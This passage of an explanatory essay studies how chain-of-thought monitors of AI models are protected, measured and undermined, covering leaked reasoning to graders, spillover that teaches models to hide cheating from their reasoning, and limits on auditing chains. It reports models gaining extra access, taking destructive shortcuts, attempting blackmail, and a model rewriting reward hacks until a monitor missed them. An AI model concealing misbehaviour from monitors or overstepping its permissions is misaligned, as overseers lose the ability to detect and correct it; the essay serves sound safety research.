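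OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood also considered it possible that staff, or the models that search training records for anomalies, would have detected remarks like these. It tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed evidence of misaligned goals or of something similarly worrying. Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would lose early evidence about the model's goals, and the problem might spread to later models that learn from its outputs.

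Whether such a small effect could change a model depends on how much training there was. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts and the reasoning changed 1% of its verdicts, the reasoning would have influenced the reward on up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more training than in almost any study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

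OpenAI reported several experiments in which various amounts of training with graded reasoning did not change certain properties of the reasoning. All but one of them graded the reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected model that OpenAI had released. Redwood found this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad intentions might disappear at a different rate, and Redwood suggested new experiments to find out.

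### How far did the chain of checks go?

By the time Redwood published its review, there were several levels of checking around OpenAI's graders.

| Level | What it examined | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Nothing: its job was to withhold the reasoning from the grader | Its own failure |
| Automated detector | Past training runs, for graders with access to the reasoning | Any effect of the exposure, and any route that its designers had not anticipated |
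| Comparison of graders | Whether access changed the rewards | Effects smaller than the usual disagreement between graders |
| Monitorability score | How well a monitor could judge the model's behaviour | The loss of rare remarks that do not affect the tests |
| Redwood's review | OpenAI's account, and its staff's answers to questions | Errors in data that only OpenAI could see |

This only partly resembles the series of monitors in the audit-regress argument. The detector did check the barrier, as premise 2 requires. Premises 2 and 3 then require a monitor that checks the detector, but the next two levels measured the damage from a leak the detector had already found, so they would not have helped with a leak it had missed. To find out how often the detector misses leaks, engineers would have to plant some.

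Redwood reviewed OpenAI's reasoning but could not inspect the training records itself. An early draft left out information Redwood needed to judge key claims, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood concluded that the case would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence to persuade, but very reasonable to one who assumed that any gaps would turn out in OpenAI's favour.

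The lower levels could also have failed for the same reason, because OpenAI supplied the data for all of them. If its records had wrongly listed a grader as unable to see the reasoning, the detector might have passed that grader, and the comparison of graders might have used it as an example of one without access. Redwood would then have received the same mistaken account.

### What do the companies check now?

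OpenAI has since recommended this barrier in its training guidelines, issued on 29 September 2026, which say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can later establish what happened. They also include audits and approval by senior leaders. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who must approve.

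The guidelines are a step towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" for AI, so the guidelines do not prove that every training run now meets the standard. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

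Monitorability tests have become more routine. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also released data and code from its monitorability tests for other developers to use, and has added results for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several older models to their system cards. Outsiders can therefore compare models over time, but wider use will not fix a score that misses rare remarks.

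Outside reviewers are also gaining more access to the evidence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, none of which Redwood could see. The same blogger, thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

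Apollo's independence has limits. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the published reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not cut material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

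Outsiders can't easily tell whether graders have seen chains of thought again since these disclosures. A lack of new reports would be weak evidence that the barriers now work, because Anthropic's error affected three models before the company reported it, and OpenAI found its own only by searching old training runs. Regular results from a detector with a known miss rate would be better evidence.

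A working barrier matters more to OpenAI now that monitorability is central to its safety cases. But the barrier may not be enough to preserve monitorability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026) studied two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing, and how far they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The team called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Redwood had warned in May that training on earlier models' outputs and spillover from rewarding answers could well do more damage than the small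 amount of accidental grading that OpenAI had found.

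## Can the excluded variable leak while the barrier holds?

A model's reasoning can lose its value as evidence even if no grader sees it. In 2025 OpenAI showed that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to misbehave without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI proposed penalising only the output instead. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that this can have the same result. The barrier held, since the graders saw only outputs, but the models also stopped mentioning the penalised behaviour in their reasoning, an effect called spillover.

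### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

A model first writes some reasoning, c, with probability p(c). It then writes an answer, y, with probability p(y | c), which depends on c because the model reads its own reasoning as it writes the answer. Suppose the reward is T + P, where T is the reward for doing the task and P is a penalty, zero or negative, for something unwelcome in the answer. Both depend on y alone. In the discussion below their earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), one of the team sets out how a basic training algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each attempt:

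change in weights ∝ (T + P) × [∇log p(c) + ∇log p(y | c)].

The term ∇log p(c) is the direction to move the weights to make that reasoning more likely, and ∇log p(y | c) does the same for the answer. The two are added because the probability of the whole attempt is p(c) × p(y | c), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that contain the penalty, P∇log p(c) and P∇log p(y | c), and each produces a form of spillover.

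The first term makes reasoning less likely if a penalised answer follows it. Suppose a model can solve a task only by looking up the solution in a file. If it mentions the file in its reasoning, it also mentions the file in its answer 60% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and mentioning the file in the answer reduces the reward by 1. Reasoning that mentions the file then earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on average, and reasoning that omits it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so training makes the model less likely to mention the file in its reasoning. This effect disappears if the model learns to keep the file out of its answers whatever it wrote in its reasoning, because both kinds of reasoning then earn 1. How much the reasoning changes therefore depends partly on whether the model first learns to omit the file from its reasoning or from its answers.

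The second term, P∇log p(y | c), has the intended effect of making the penalised answer less likely. But the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns not to mention the file in its answers may become less likely to mention it anywhere. This could happen even if the reasoning had no influence on the wording of the answer.

Noninterference holds throughout. The reward never changes when a tester swaps the reasoning and keeps the answer fixed, as in the paired runs described earlier. The first mechanism works through the answer, a route the test deliberately leaves open. The second works through the weights, which the test does not examine.

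### What the experiments found

Drori and colleagues trained small open Qwen models in three settings, each with a reward that combined task success with a penalty for some feature of the output. The penalty came from either a search for particular text or a language model judge. To measure monitorability, they applied the same test to the reasoning but never used the result in training. They averaged ten runs of each kind.

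In the first setting, Qwen3-8B had access to a computer terminal and had to solve a puzzle and submit its solution to a checking program. The researchers randomised the correct answer so that the only reliable way to find it was to read the program's code. They penalised either the word "verifier" or any talk of reading the code. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, so it must have been reading the code, but it mentioned this less often in its reasoning.

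In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The correct answer was again random, and only the hint revealed it. When the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less in its reasoning.

In the remaining setting, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative disappeared from its reasoning too. This is weaker evidence of concealment, because a model that stops writing the expression may have changed its method. It still shows that a penalty on outputs can alter how a model reasons.

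In a version of the terminal puzzle reported in the earlier research note, Qwen3-4B solved 93.8% of the tasks without a penalty and 82.6% when a judge penalised talk of reading the code. The judge's score for such talk in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13. In a single run of 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the score fell further, to 0.05, while the success rate recovered to 87%. This weakens one reader's suggestion that the lower success rate might be good news because developers would have less reason to use rewards that make a model worse at its task.

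Text searches can exaggerate the effect. When the team penalised the phrase "ground truth", it almost disappeared from the reasoning, but the model usually wrote "answer" instead. A person reading the reasoning might still have understood what the model was doing. The results with a judge are harder to dismiss.

Critics of the note raised other doubts. The researchers had designed the task so that the model could succeed only by cheating, and the cheating took little or no reasoning. A model of this size may also barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case spillover should be weaker in larger models. Perhaps most importantly, the judge saw only the model's explanations of the commands it ran, not the commands themselves, so it penalized the model for admitting to cheating rather than for cheating. A grader that detected the cheating would give the model a reason to stop.

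Spillover can extend beyond the tasks used in training. In some runs with Qwen3-4B, penalizing the summary after the reasoning also suppressed mentions of cheating in the reasoning itself on kinds of task the model had never trained on. Those tasks didn't require written reasoning either, so they don't show what happens when a model has to write out its reasoning in order to cheat.

### Two remedies

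The first remedy, which Drori and colleagues take from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is to use two models. One, the "mind", writes the reasoning, and the other, the "face", reads it and writes the answer. They share no weights, so training the face to avoid certain words cannot change the mind's weights. But if the mind still receives the full reward, it will learn to avoid reasoning that leads the face to give penalised answers. In the research note, using separate models kept the penalised word in the reasoning in some runs but not in others.

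The second remedy, reward targeting, deletes the term P∇log p(c). The update becomes

T∇log p(c) + (T + P)∇log p(y | c).

The penalty now acts only on the answer. But if one model writes both parts, the penalty can still affect the other part through the shared weights. With both remedies in place, the mind learns only from T, the reward for doing the task.

In the terminal puzzle, combining the two remedies removed the spillover entirely and the reward stayed high. In the polynomial task, the combination restored most of the missing derivatives without lowering the reward. In the questions with hints, the models mentioned the hint about as often as they did without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also kept the hint visible there but lowered the reward. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve on ordinary training in both monitorability and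 task performance, which fits the first two settings but not the third.

Running two models also takes more computation. One of the researchers put the upper limit at twice that of a single model, and their own unoptimised runs took 30% longer. A smaller face would reduce the computation needed, since its job is easier.

Reward targeting also requires a penalty, P, that developers can separate from the rest of the reward. If people give each answer one overall rating for accuracy and tone, developers have no separate P to remove. They cannot delete T∇log p(c) either, because the model would not learn to reason better without it.

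That remaining term can help monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that training in effect searches for the reasoning most useful for reaching a well-rewarded answer, which is one reason to expect the reasoning to be informative. In the two large training runs OpenAI examined, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, presented at ICML 2026, compared several model families and found that early gains of this kind depend strongly on the training data, including its variety. So rewarding answers can make reasoning more or less revealing, and a developer who knows only that the barrier held cannot tell which has happened.

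### A decline in a large model

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained worse than Sol's in two sets of tests.

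Astra can also control its reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Not long before, OpenAI had described the lack of such control as a safety advantage in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

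Spillover is one possible cause of Astra's control over its reasoning, but OpenAI has not confirmed this and is still investigating. That control grew during reinforcement learning, as spillover might predict. But it also grew alongside Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, so Astra may simply write less because it needs to write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave evidence. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, a sensitive monitor that had access to both actions and reasoning missed almost none of the sabotage.

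### Is checking the property a second monitor?

Suppose a detector correctly reports that no grader has received any reasoning. A second monitor confirms that the detector works, a third confirms the second, and so on. Every report could be true while spillover made the reasoning useless. A longer chain would not help, because each monitor checks only the barrier or another monitor. Somebody has to check monitorability, the property the barrier was meant to protect.

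OpenAI measures monitorability with three types of test. In the first, testers add something to the task, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that it influenced the answer. In the second, the model solves problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict something testers can verify independently, such as whether the model's code cheats. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

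Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a model cheats on half its tasks and its reasoning always differs when it does, the reasoning carries one bit of information about cheating. If the reasoning is the same either way, it carries none, and no monitor that reads only the reasoning can do better than guessing. But a monitor that doesn't recognise the difference will also be guessing, even when the reasoning carries the full bit. Some mutual information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for monitorability but not sufficient.

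Logically, testing monitorability is part of the first monitor's job, once that job is more fully specified. The designers wanted reasoning that would remain good evidence, and "no grader reads the reasoning" captured only part of that requirement. The test does not check the detector, so it is not the next link in the regress. In practice, though, it is a separate process that takes extra work and can produce its own errors. Engineers can check a barrier by reading code and sampling a grader's inputs, but monitorability depends on what training has done to the weights, so they have to run the model to test it and repeat the test as training continues.

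The test of the property cannot replace the test of the barrier either, because the two failures call for different repairs.

| Barrier | Monitorability | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Stays high | The terminal puzzle without a penalty | Nothing |
| Holds | Falls | The same puzzle with a penalty on outputs | The reward or the training method |
| Fails | Stays high | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as far as OpenAI's tests could tell | The barrier |
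| Fails | Falls | Training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning | The barrier and the model |

Checking the barrier also gives earlier warning. A leak in the code is visible before training starts, while a fall in monitorability appears only after some damage has occurred. That fall may also be too small or too narrow for the tests to detect.

A barrier either passes the reasoning to the grader or doesn't, but monitorability comes in degrees, so someone must decide how much loss is too much. OpenAI says it will not accept monitorability declining further past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. OpenAI does not specify the limit in the system card.

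Developers could instead try to restore monitorability by training for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had been degraded by earlier training, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models without such damage. The training objective does not use a monitor's verdict, which reduces the incentive to fool one. But the reasoning is no longer an excluded variable, because training now optimises it. Mutual information also does not guarantee that a monitor can understand the reasoning, so developers would still need to test monitorability separately.

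## Does acting on a monitor's verdict put the variable back into the objective?

A monitor is useless if nobody acts on its verdict, but according to premise 6 of the optimisation version of the argument, acting on the verdict makes it part of the objective. This is literally true, since a company that discards a single model because of its chain of thought has selected on chain of thought once. But one such decision puts far less pressure on models than a reward in every training episode, and the argument works only if the pressure is strong enough to make the monitor unreliable.

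Filtering training data is a form of selection that is easy to overlook. Anthropic tries not to train against monitors that read the chain of thought, but in April 2026 it listed an exception for Claude Mythos Preview, in addition to the error that exposed 8% of episodes. Part of the model's training was imitating transcripts from earlier models, and some of those transcripts had gone through filters that could read the chain of thought. No grader scored the reasoning, but the new model learned from examples that may have been selected partly on the basis of its predecessors' reasoning.

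### How does Anthropic separate finding problems from fixing them?

The standard way to limit the influence of test results in machine learning is to fit a model on a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and keep a test set for the final measurement. The validation score gradually becomes too favourable because developers keep whichever versions happen to do well on it, and the untouched test set shows by how much.

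In April 2026 Anthropic described a similar arrangement for correcting its models' behaviour. Its monitors and audits serve as the test set, so it neither trains against them nor uses them to compare possible fixes. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple, static evaluation that recreates it and try fixes on that. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors' findings still inform training "indirectly".

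For example, its models had begun to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance in existing training data, which had taught the models to react to certain features of a prompt's style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so they could still use such requests to test whether the fix worked. Blackmail, which some models had attempted when acting as agents, was harder to correct. That fix took several months and used training data very unlike the test that had revealed the problem.

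During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra access rights or took destructive shortcuts around obstacles. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this behaviour. It deliberately made them unlike its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. The new environments also gave no reward for finishing the task, so a model could not get more reward by misbehaving discreetly to finish it.

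This arrangement stops a model from learning a monitor's quirks directly through its rewards. It also helps expose superficial fixes, because a fix that works only on the recreated problem should fail when the monitors check for the problem in another form. But staff still have to judge whether they understand the problem's cause well enough and whether the new training data really differ from the tests. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on a held-out property by accident, for instance by training on honeypots, which are staged temptations to misbehave.

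The separation also doesn't prevent staff from trying one fix after another until the monitors stop raising alarms. Even if each fix rested on careful analysis, the series as a whole would still select for models that don't set off the monitors. Anthropic has sometimes left a problem alone instead. For example, it chose not to correct its models' whistleblowing because it had not done the analysis that a principled fix would require.

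### How does reusing a test set spoil it?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how quickly careful-looking work can spoil a test set, which they call a holdout. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss. The numbers had nothing to do with the labels, so no rule could predict the labels correctly more than half the time.

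Half of the records went into a training set and half into a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout. The analyst then combined the strongest 500 into a rule in which each variable had one vote. On the holdout, the rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. Using the holdout only to confirm what the training set suggested was enough to fit the rule to chance correlations in both.

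Their remedy, a program called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity, the program compares the averages in the training set and the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, the program kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

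Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) counts this as a limitation and proposes a method that handles a wider class of hypotheses. For monitors, this matters because routine approvals reveal very little. Dwork and colleagues make this explicit in a second program, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. If a team may ask 1,000 questions and the program stops at the third failure, there are about 167 million possible sequences of answers. Identifying the one that occurred takes about 27 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if there were no limit on failures.

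### How large can the bias be?

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, converted this kind of information into a limit on error. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to choices among infinitely many candidates. Suppose a team scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on each of n test cases and uses the results to choose one. The winner will usually owe part of its score to luck, and the bias is the average amount by which its score exceeds what it would get on new cases. The bias satisfies

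bias ≤ √(I/(2n)),

where I is the mutual information between the test data and the choice, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). If the team would have made the same choice whatever cases it had drawn, I is zero and there is no bias.

The formula comes from a more general limit, σ√(2I), where σ measures how widely a candidate's average score can vary by chance. For a single score between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. Averaging over n independent cases divides this bound by √n, and substituting 1/(2√n) for σ gives the formula.

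Choosing one of 1,024 candidates reveals at most 10 bits about the test cases, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify any candidate. That is 6.93 nats, so with 1,000 cases the winner's score overstates its true pass rate by at most √(6.93/2000), or about 0.059, on average. If winners chosen this way average 0.95 on the test cases, they will average at least 0.89 on new ones. The actual bias can be close to this limit. If every candidate passes each case with probability one half, independently of the others, the bias is about 0.051.

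| Use of the test results | Most information revealed | Limit on bias with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 |
| Choose between two models | 1 bit | 0.019 |
| Pick at random from the best 32 of 1,024 | 5 bits | 0.042 |
| Pick the best of 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.059 |
| Ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions, stopping at the third failure | 27 bits | 0.097 |
| Reveal one bit in each of a million training episodes | 1,000,000 bits | 18.6 |

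The last figure is uninformative because a score between 0 and 1 cannot be wrong by more than 1. With 1,000 cases, the limit reaches 1 at about 2,885 bits, and a training run that revealed one bit per episode could pass that point in its first 3,000 episodes. Beyond that point, the formula can't rule out a large bias, though this doesn't prove that training produces one.

The actual leak is often smaller than the maximum. A candidate that is clearly better than the rest would win on almost any set of cases, so choosing it reveals little about the cases the team happened to draw. In a simulation by Russo and Zou with 1,000 candidates, only one of which had real merit, the bias fell as that candidate's advantage grew. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) derives a tighter limit from the information that a choice reveals about each case separately.

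The formula also requires that the cases be independent random draws from the population that matters, and that nobody has used them to create the candidates. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how the population requirement can fail. The most worrying behaviour in early versions appeared when employees used the model for complex work, outside the evaluation suite. The formula would not have limited the error in that setting, however many fresh evaluation cases Anthropic had drawn.

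I must also count everything that people learned from the cases, not just the final choice. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 3,000-letter account of a failure could in principle exceed the 2,885-bit limit. Most of that information would concern the problem rather than chance features of the sample, but the two are hard to separate. A company whose staff read monitors' findings in detail therefore can't treat each finding as one bit.

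The formula limits the average error, so the error in any one choice may be larger. Positive and negative errors can also cancel in that average. Xu and Raginsky give a separate limit on the average absolute error, which is about 0.062 for the best of 1,024.

### What if the monitor has a blind spot?

All of this concerns luck in the choice of test cases. A monitor may also have a consistent fault, such as never recognising a certain kind of cheating. More test cases will not help, because the monitor will make the same mistake on them. The bias in the formula could be zero even if the winning model cheats on every task.

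A simple probability bound limits how far selection can exploit a monitor's blind spot. Suppose one model in a million has a habit that fools the monitor. If a team trains 1,024 models without using the monitor, the chance that any of them has the habit is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. The chance that the team picks such a model when it chooses the one with the best verdict can be no higher. Dwork and colleagues use a similar bound in their proofs. But the bound is no help if the habit occurs in one model in ten. It also fails if the team uses verdicts on earlier models to design later ones, since the habit may then become more common.

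An experiment by Anthropic shows how much repeated feedback can matter. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that a training monitor reliably detected, with the goal of making detection less likely. A single attempt lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack was still detected often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then gave the model up to ten rounds of five variants each and showed it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. This brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically hostile because the company doesn't train against the monitor. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more attempts from that of seeing the monitor's reasoning, but training against a monitor would give a model at least the repeated attempts.

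### Is validating against a detector different from training against it?

Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), argues that using a detector to check trained models is very different from training models against it. He imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training a model, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

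If the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, the chance that it is aligned is exactly 50%, however many models fail first. Training against the test would probably make that chance much lower. MacDermott assumes that a slight change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass, and training that rewarded a pass would tend to find that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%.

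He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the first person to read it looks up the answer.

MacDermott's developer benefits from retrying because one idea in ten works. This is consistent with the earlier example of a team that retrained until a cheating model got past its monitor, because every model in that example cheated and retrying could only find a cheat that the monitor missed. MacDermott accepts that the benefit nearly disappears with worse odds. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

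Retrying also means training several models. Only 18% of the models in his example pass, so the developer will train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Three independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned to about 99%, but the developer would need to train about 14 models on average. Tests with shared blind spots would raise that chance by less.

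As MacDermott admits, developers don't pick ideas at random but use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get rather than just a pass. Both habits allow overfitting. He thinks overfitting has been a much smaller problem for validation than for training, and the information limit helps explain why, since a few dozen choices carry far less information than a million rewards.

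Readers of the debate raised a more damaging objection, that the developer's ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a failure is evidence that none of the ideas works, so if one model fails before another passes, the one that passes has only a 10% chance. After two failures, the chance is 1.2%. A developer who keeps retrying until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test. The number of failures is therefore part of the evidence, and a developer who reports only the final pass leaves it out.

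A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, challenges the claim that training against a test is always worse. It writes the effect of a pass in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one does).

In MacDermott's example this is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test will probably reduce the ratio in brackets, but it may also raise the odds before the test. If it increased the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, the developer would still have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% without the training. An increase to only 30% would leave the developer worse off. The reply suggests that such training is more likely to help early, before a model's values have settled and while it is too weak to fake a pass. *Should We Train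 Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training against an imperfect measure of good behaviour can produce good behaviour.

The reply also recommends using failures to learn which ideas are bad, instead of discarding failed models and retrying at random. This is close to what Anthropic does when it looks for the root cause of a problem. It should raise the share of aligned models, but it also gives the test more influence over what the developer builds. MacDermott's distinction is therefore sound for a developer who retries blindly, but it weakens as the developer learns more from each verdict. Learning from failures may still be worthwhile, as long as the developer reserves another test that played no part in it.

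### Does the leak shrink from layer to layer?

Acting on a second monitor's verdicts about the first is also a form of selection. How much information this leaks about the second monitor's test cases depends on what people do with the verdicts. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a choice based only on a summary of some data cannot reveal more about the data than the summary does. Russo and Zou apply it to an analyst who looks at a chart of a dataset and notes only the number of clusters. Similarly, if the second monitor affects training only through occasional decisions about the first, those decisions limit how much information about its test cases can leak.

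Suppose the first monitor's verdict counts towards the reward in a million episodes, which could reveal a million bits. The second monitor has its own 1,000 test cases, and engineers use it once a month to choose among 16 versions of the first. Each choice reveals at most 4 bits, so a year of choices reveals at most 48, which limits the bias to about 0.13. The engineers use a third monitor, also with 1,000 cases, only to decide once a year whether to keep or replace the second. Each decision reveals at most one bit, which limits the bias to 0.019. If the engineers also replaced the second monitor's cases every month, the bits it reveals would not accumulate, and the bias limit for each choice would be about 0.037.

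The leak shrinks in this example because decisions become rarer and simpler at each level, and because each monitor has its own cases. Adding a level does not by itself create these conditions. If engineers consulted the second monitor after every training run and adjusted the run until it passed, the second monitor's verdict would soon come under much the same pressure as the first's.

According to Premise 8, every verdict needs a firewall to keep it out of the objective. At the upper levels, a cap on the number of decisions based on a verdict can largely serve this purpose, and a team can keep a running count of how often each verdict has changed something. The cap does not address blind spots that the monitors share. If the second monitor misses the same kind of cheating as the first, training against the first will produce models that fool both, even if nobody has ever acted on the second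 monitor's verdict.

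## Can a fixed, untrained auditor end the chain?

A monitor that learns from the system it checks may learn to approve of it. A fixed auditor avoids this danger because no feedback from the system changes it, which makes it an obvious candidate for the last monitor in the chain.

A smoke alarm is a simple fixed auditor. It is not rewarded for staying silent, and complaints about burnt toast do not train it to ignore smoke. A monitor trained on its users' reactions might learn to ignore real problems. If engineers labeled every alarm they disliked as a mistake and retrained the monitor on those labels, it would raise fewer alarms whether or not the system had improved.

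A fixed auditor also doesn't drift, so one examination of it stays at least partly valid. Engineers who run the same transcripts through it a year later will get the same verdicts, apart from any randomness in the auditor. But the share of cheats it catches can still change if the system attempts different ones.

Suppose an auditor always recognises one kind of cheat and never recognises another. At first 95% of the system's cheats are of the recognisable kind, so a test puts the detection rate at 95%. Then the developers add the verdict to the reward, and each round of training doubles the ratio of unrecognised cheats to recognised ones. After five rounds the auditor catches 37% of cheats, and after ten it catches 1.8%. Even if only one cheat in a million were unrecognisable at the start, about half would be after 20 rounds. Retraining might have removed this blind spot, but a fixed auditor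 keeps it. Keeping the auditor fixed protects it from training pressure but leaves the pressure on the system, which is what premise 7 describes.

### What does "untrained" mean?

People use the word for several kinds of auditor, and each kind leaves something different to check.

| Auditor | Example | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | A text search for a command that skips tests | Whether the rule covers the misconduct that matters |
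| Model trained on other data, then frozen | A lie detector fitted to labelled examples | Its original training, and whether that training suits this system |
| Model never updated on this system's behaviour | A general language model with written instructions | The same, and every later change of model or instructions |

Only a hand-written rule is fully untrained. The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are mostly language models, so the training they had before they became auditors needs its own check.

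At Anthropic, much of that vouching comes from people reading transcripts. Claude models graded and monitored Claude Mythos Preview, and a monitor might in principle cover up for a model so similar to itself. Anthropic therefore had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. These matter most because researchers can't find what a monitor missed by reading only what it flagged. The researchers found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also staged situations in which a monitor might overlook another copy's misconduct, and saw nothing worrying. Those tests are weaker evidence because another Claude model did most of the grading.

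When Anthropic tested its training monitor, it was auditing an auditor, which is the next link that premise 3 calls for. The monitor caught about 90% of known reward hacks and withstood one attempt to disguise them, but it failed when the disguises were revised repeatedly. The result is useful mainly for showing how the monitor's use should be limited. The 90% figure applies to hacks that people already knew about, and it would soon stop applying if Anthropic began to train against the monitor.

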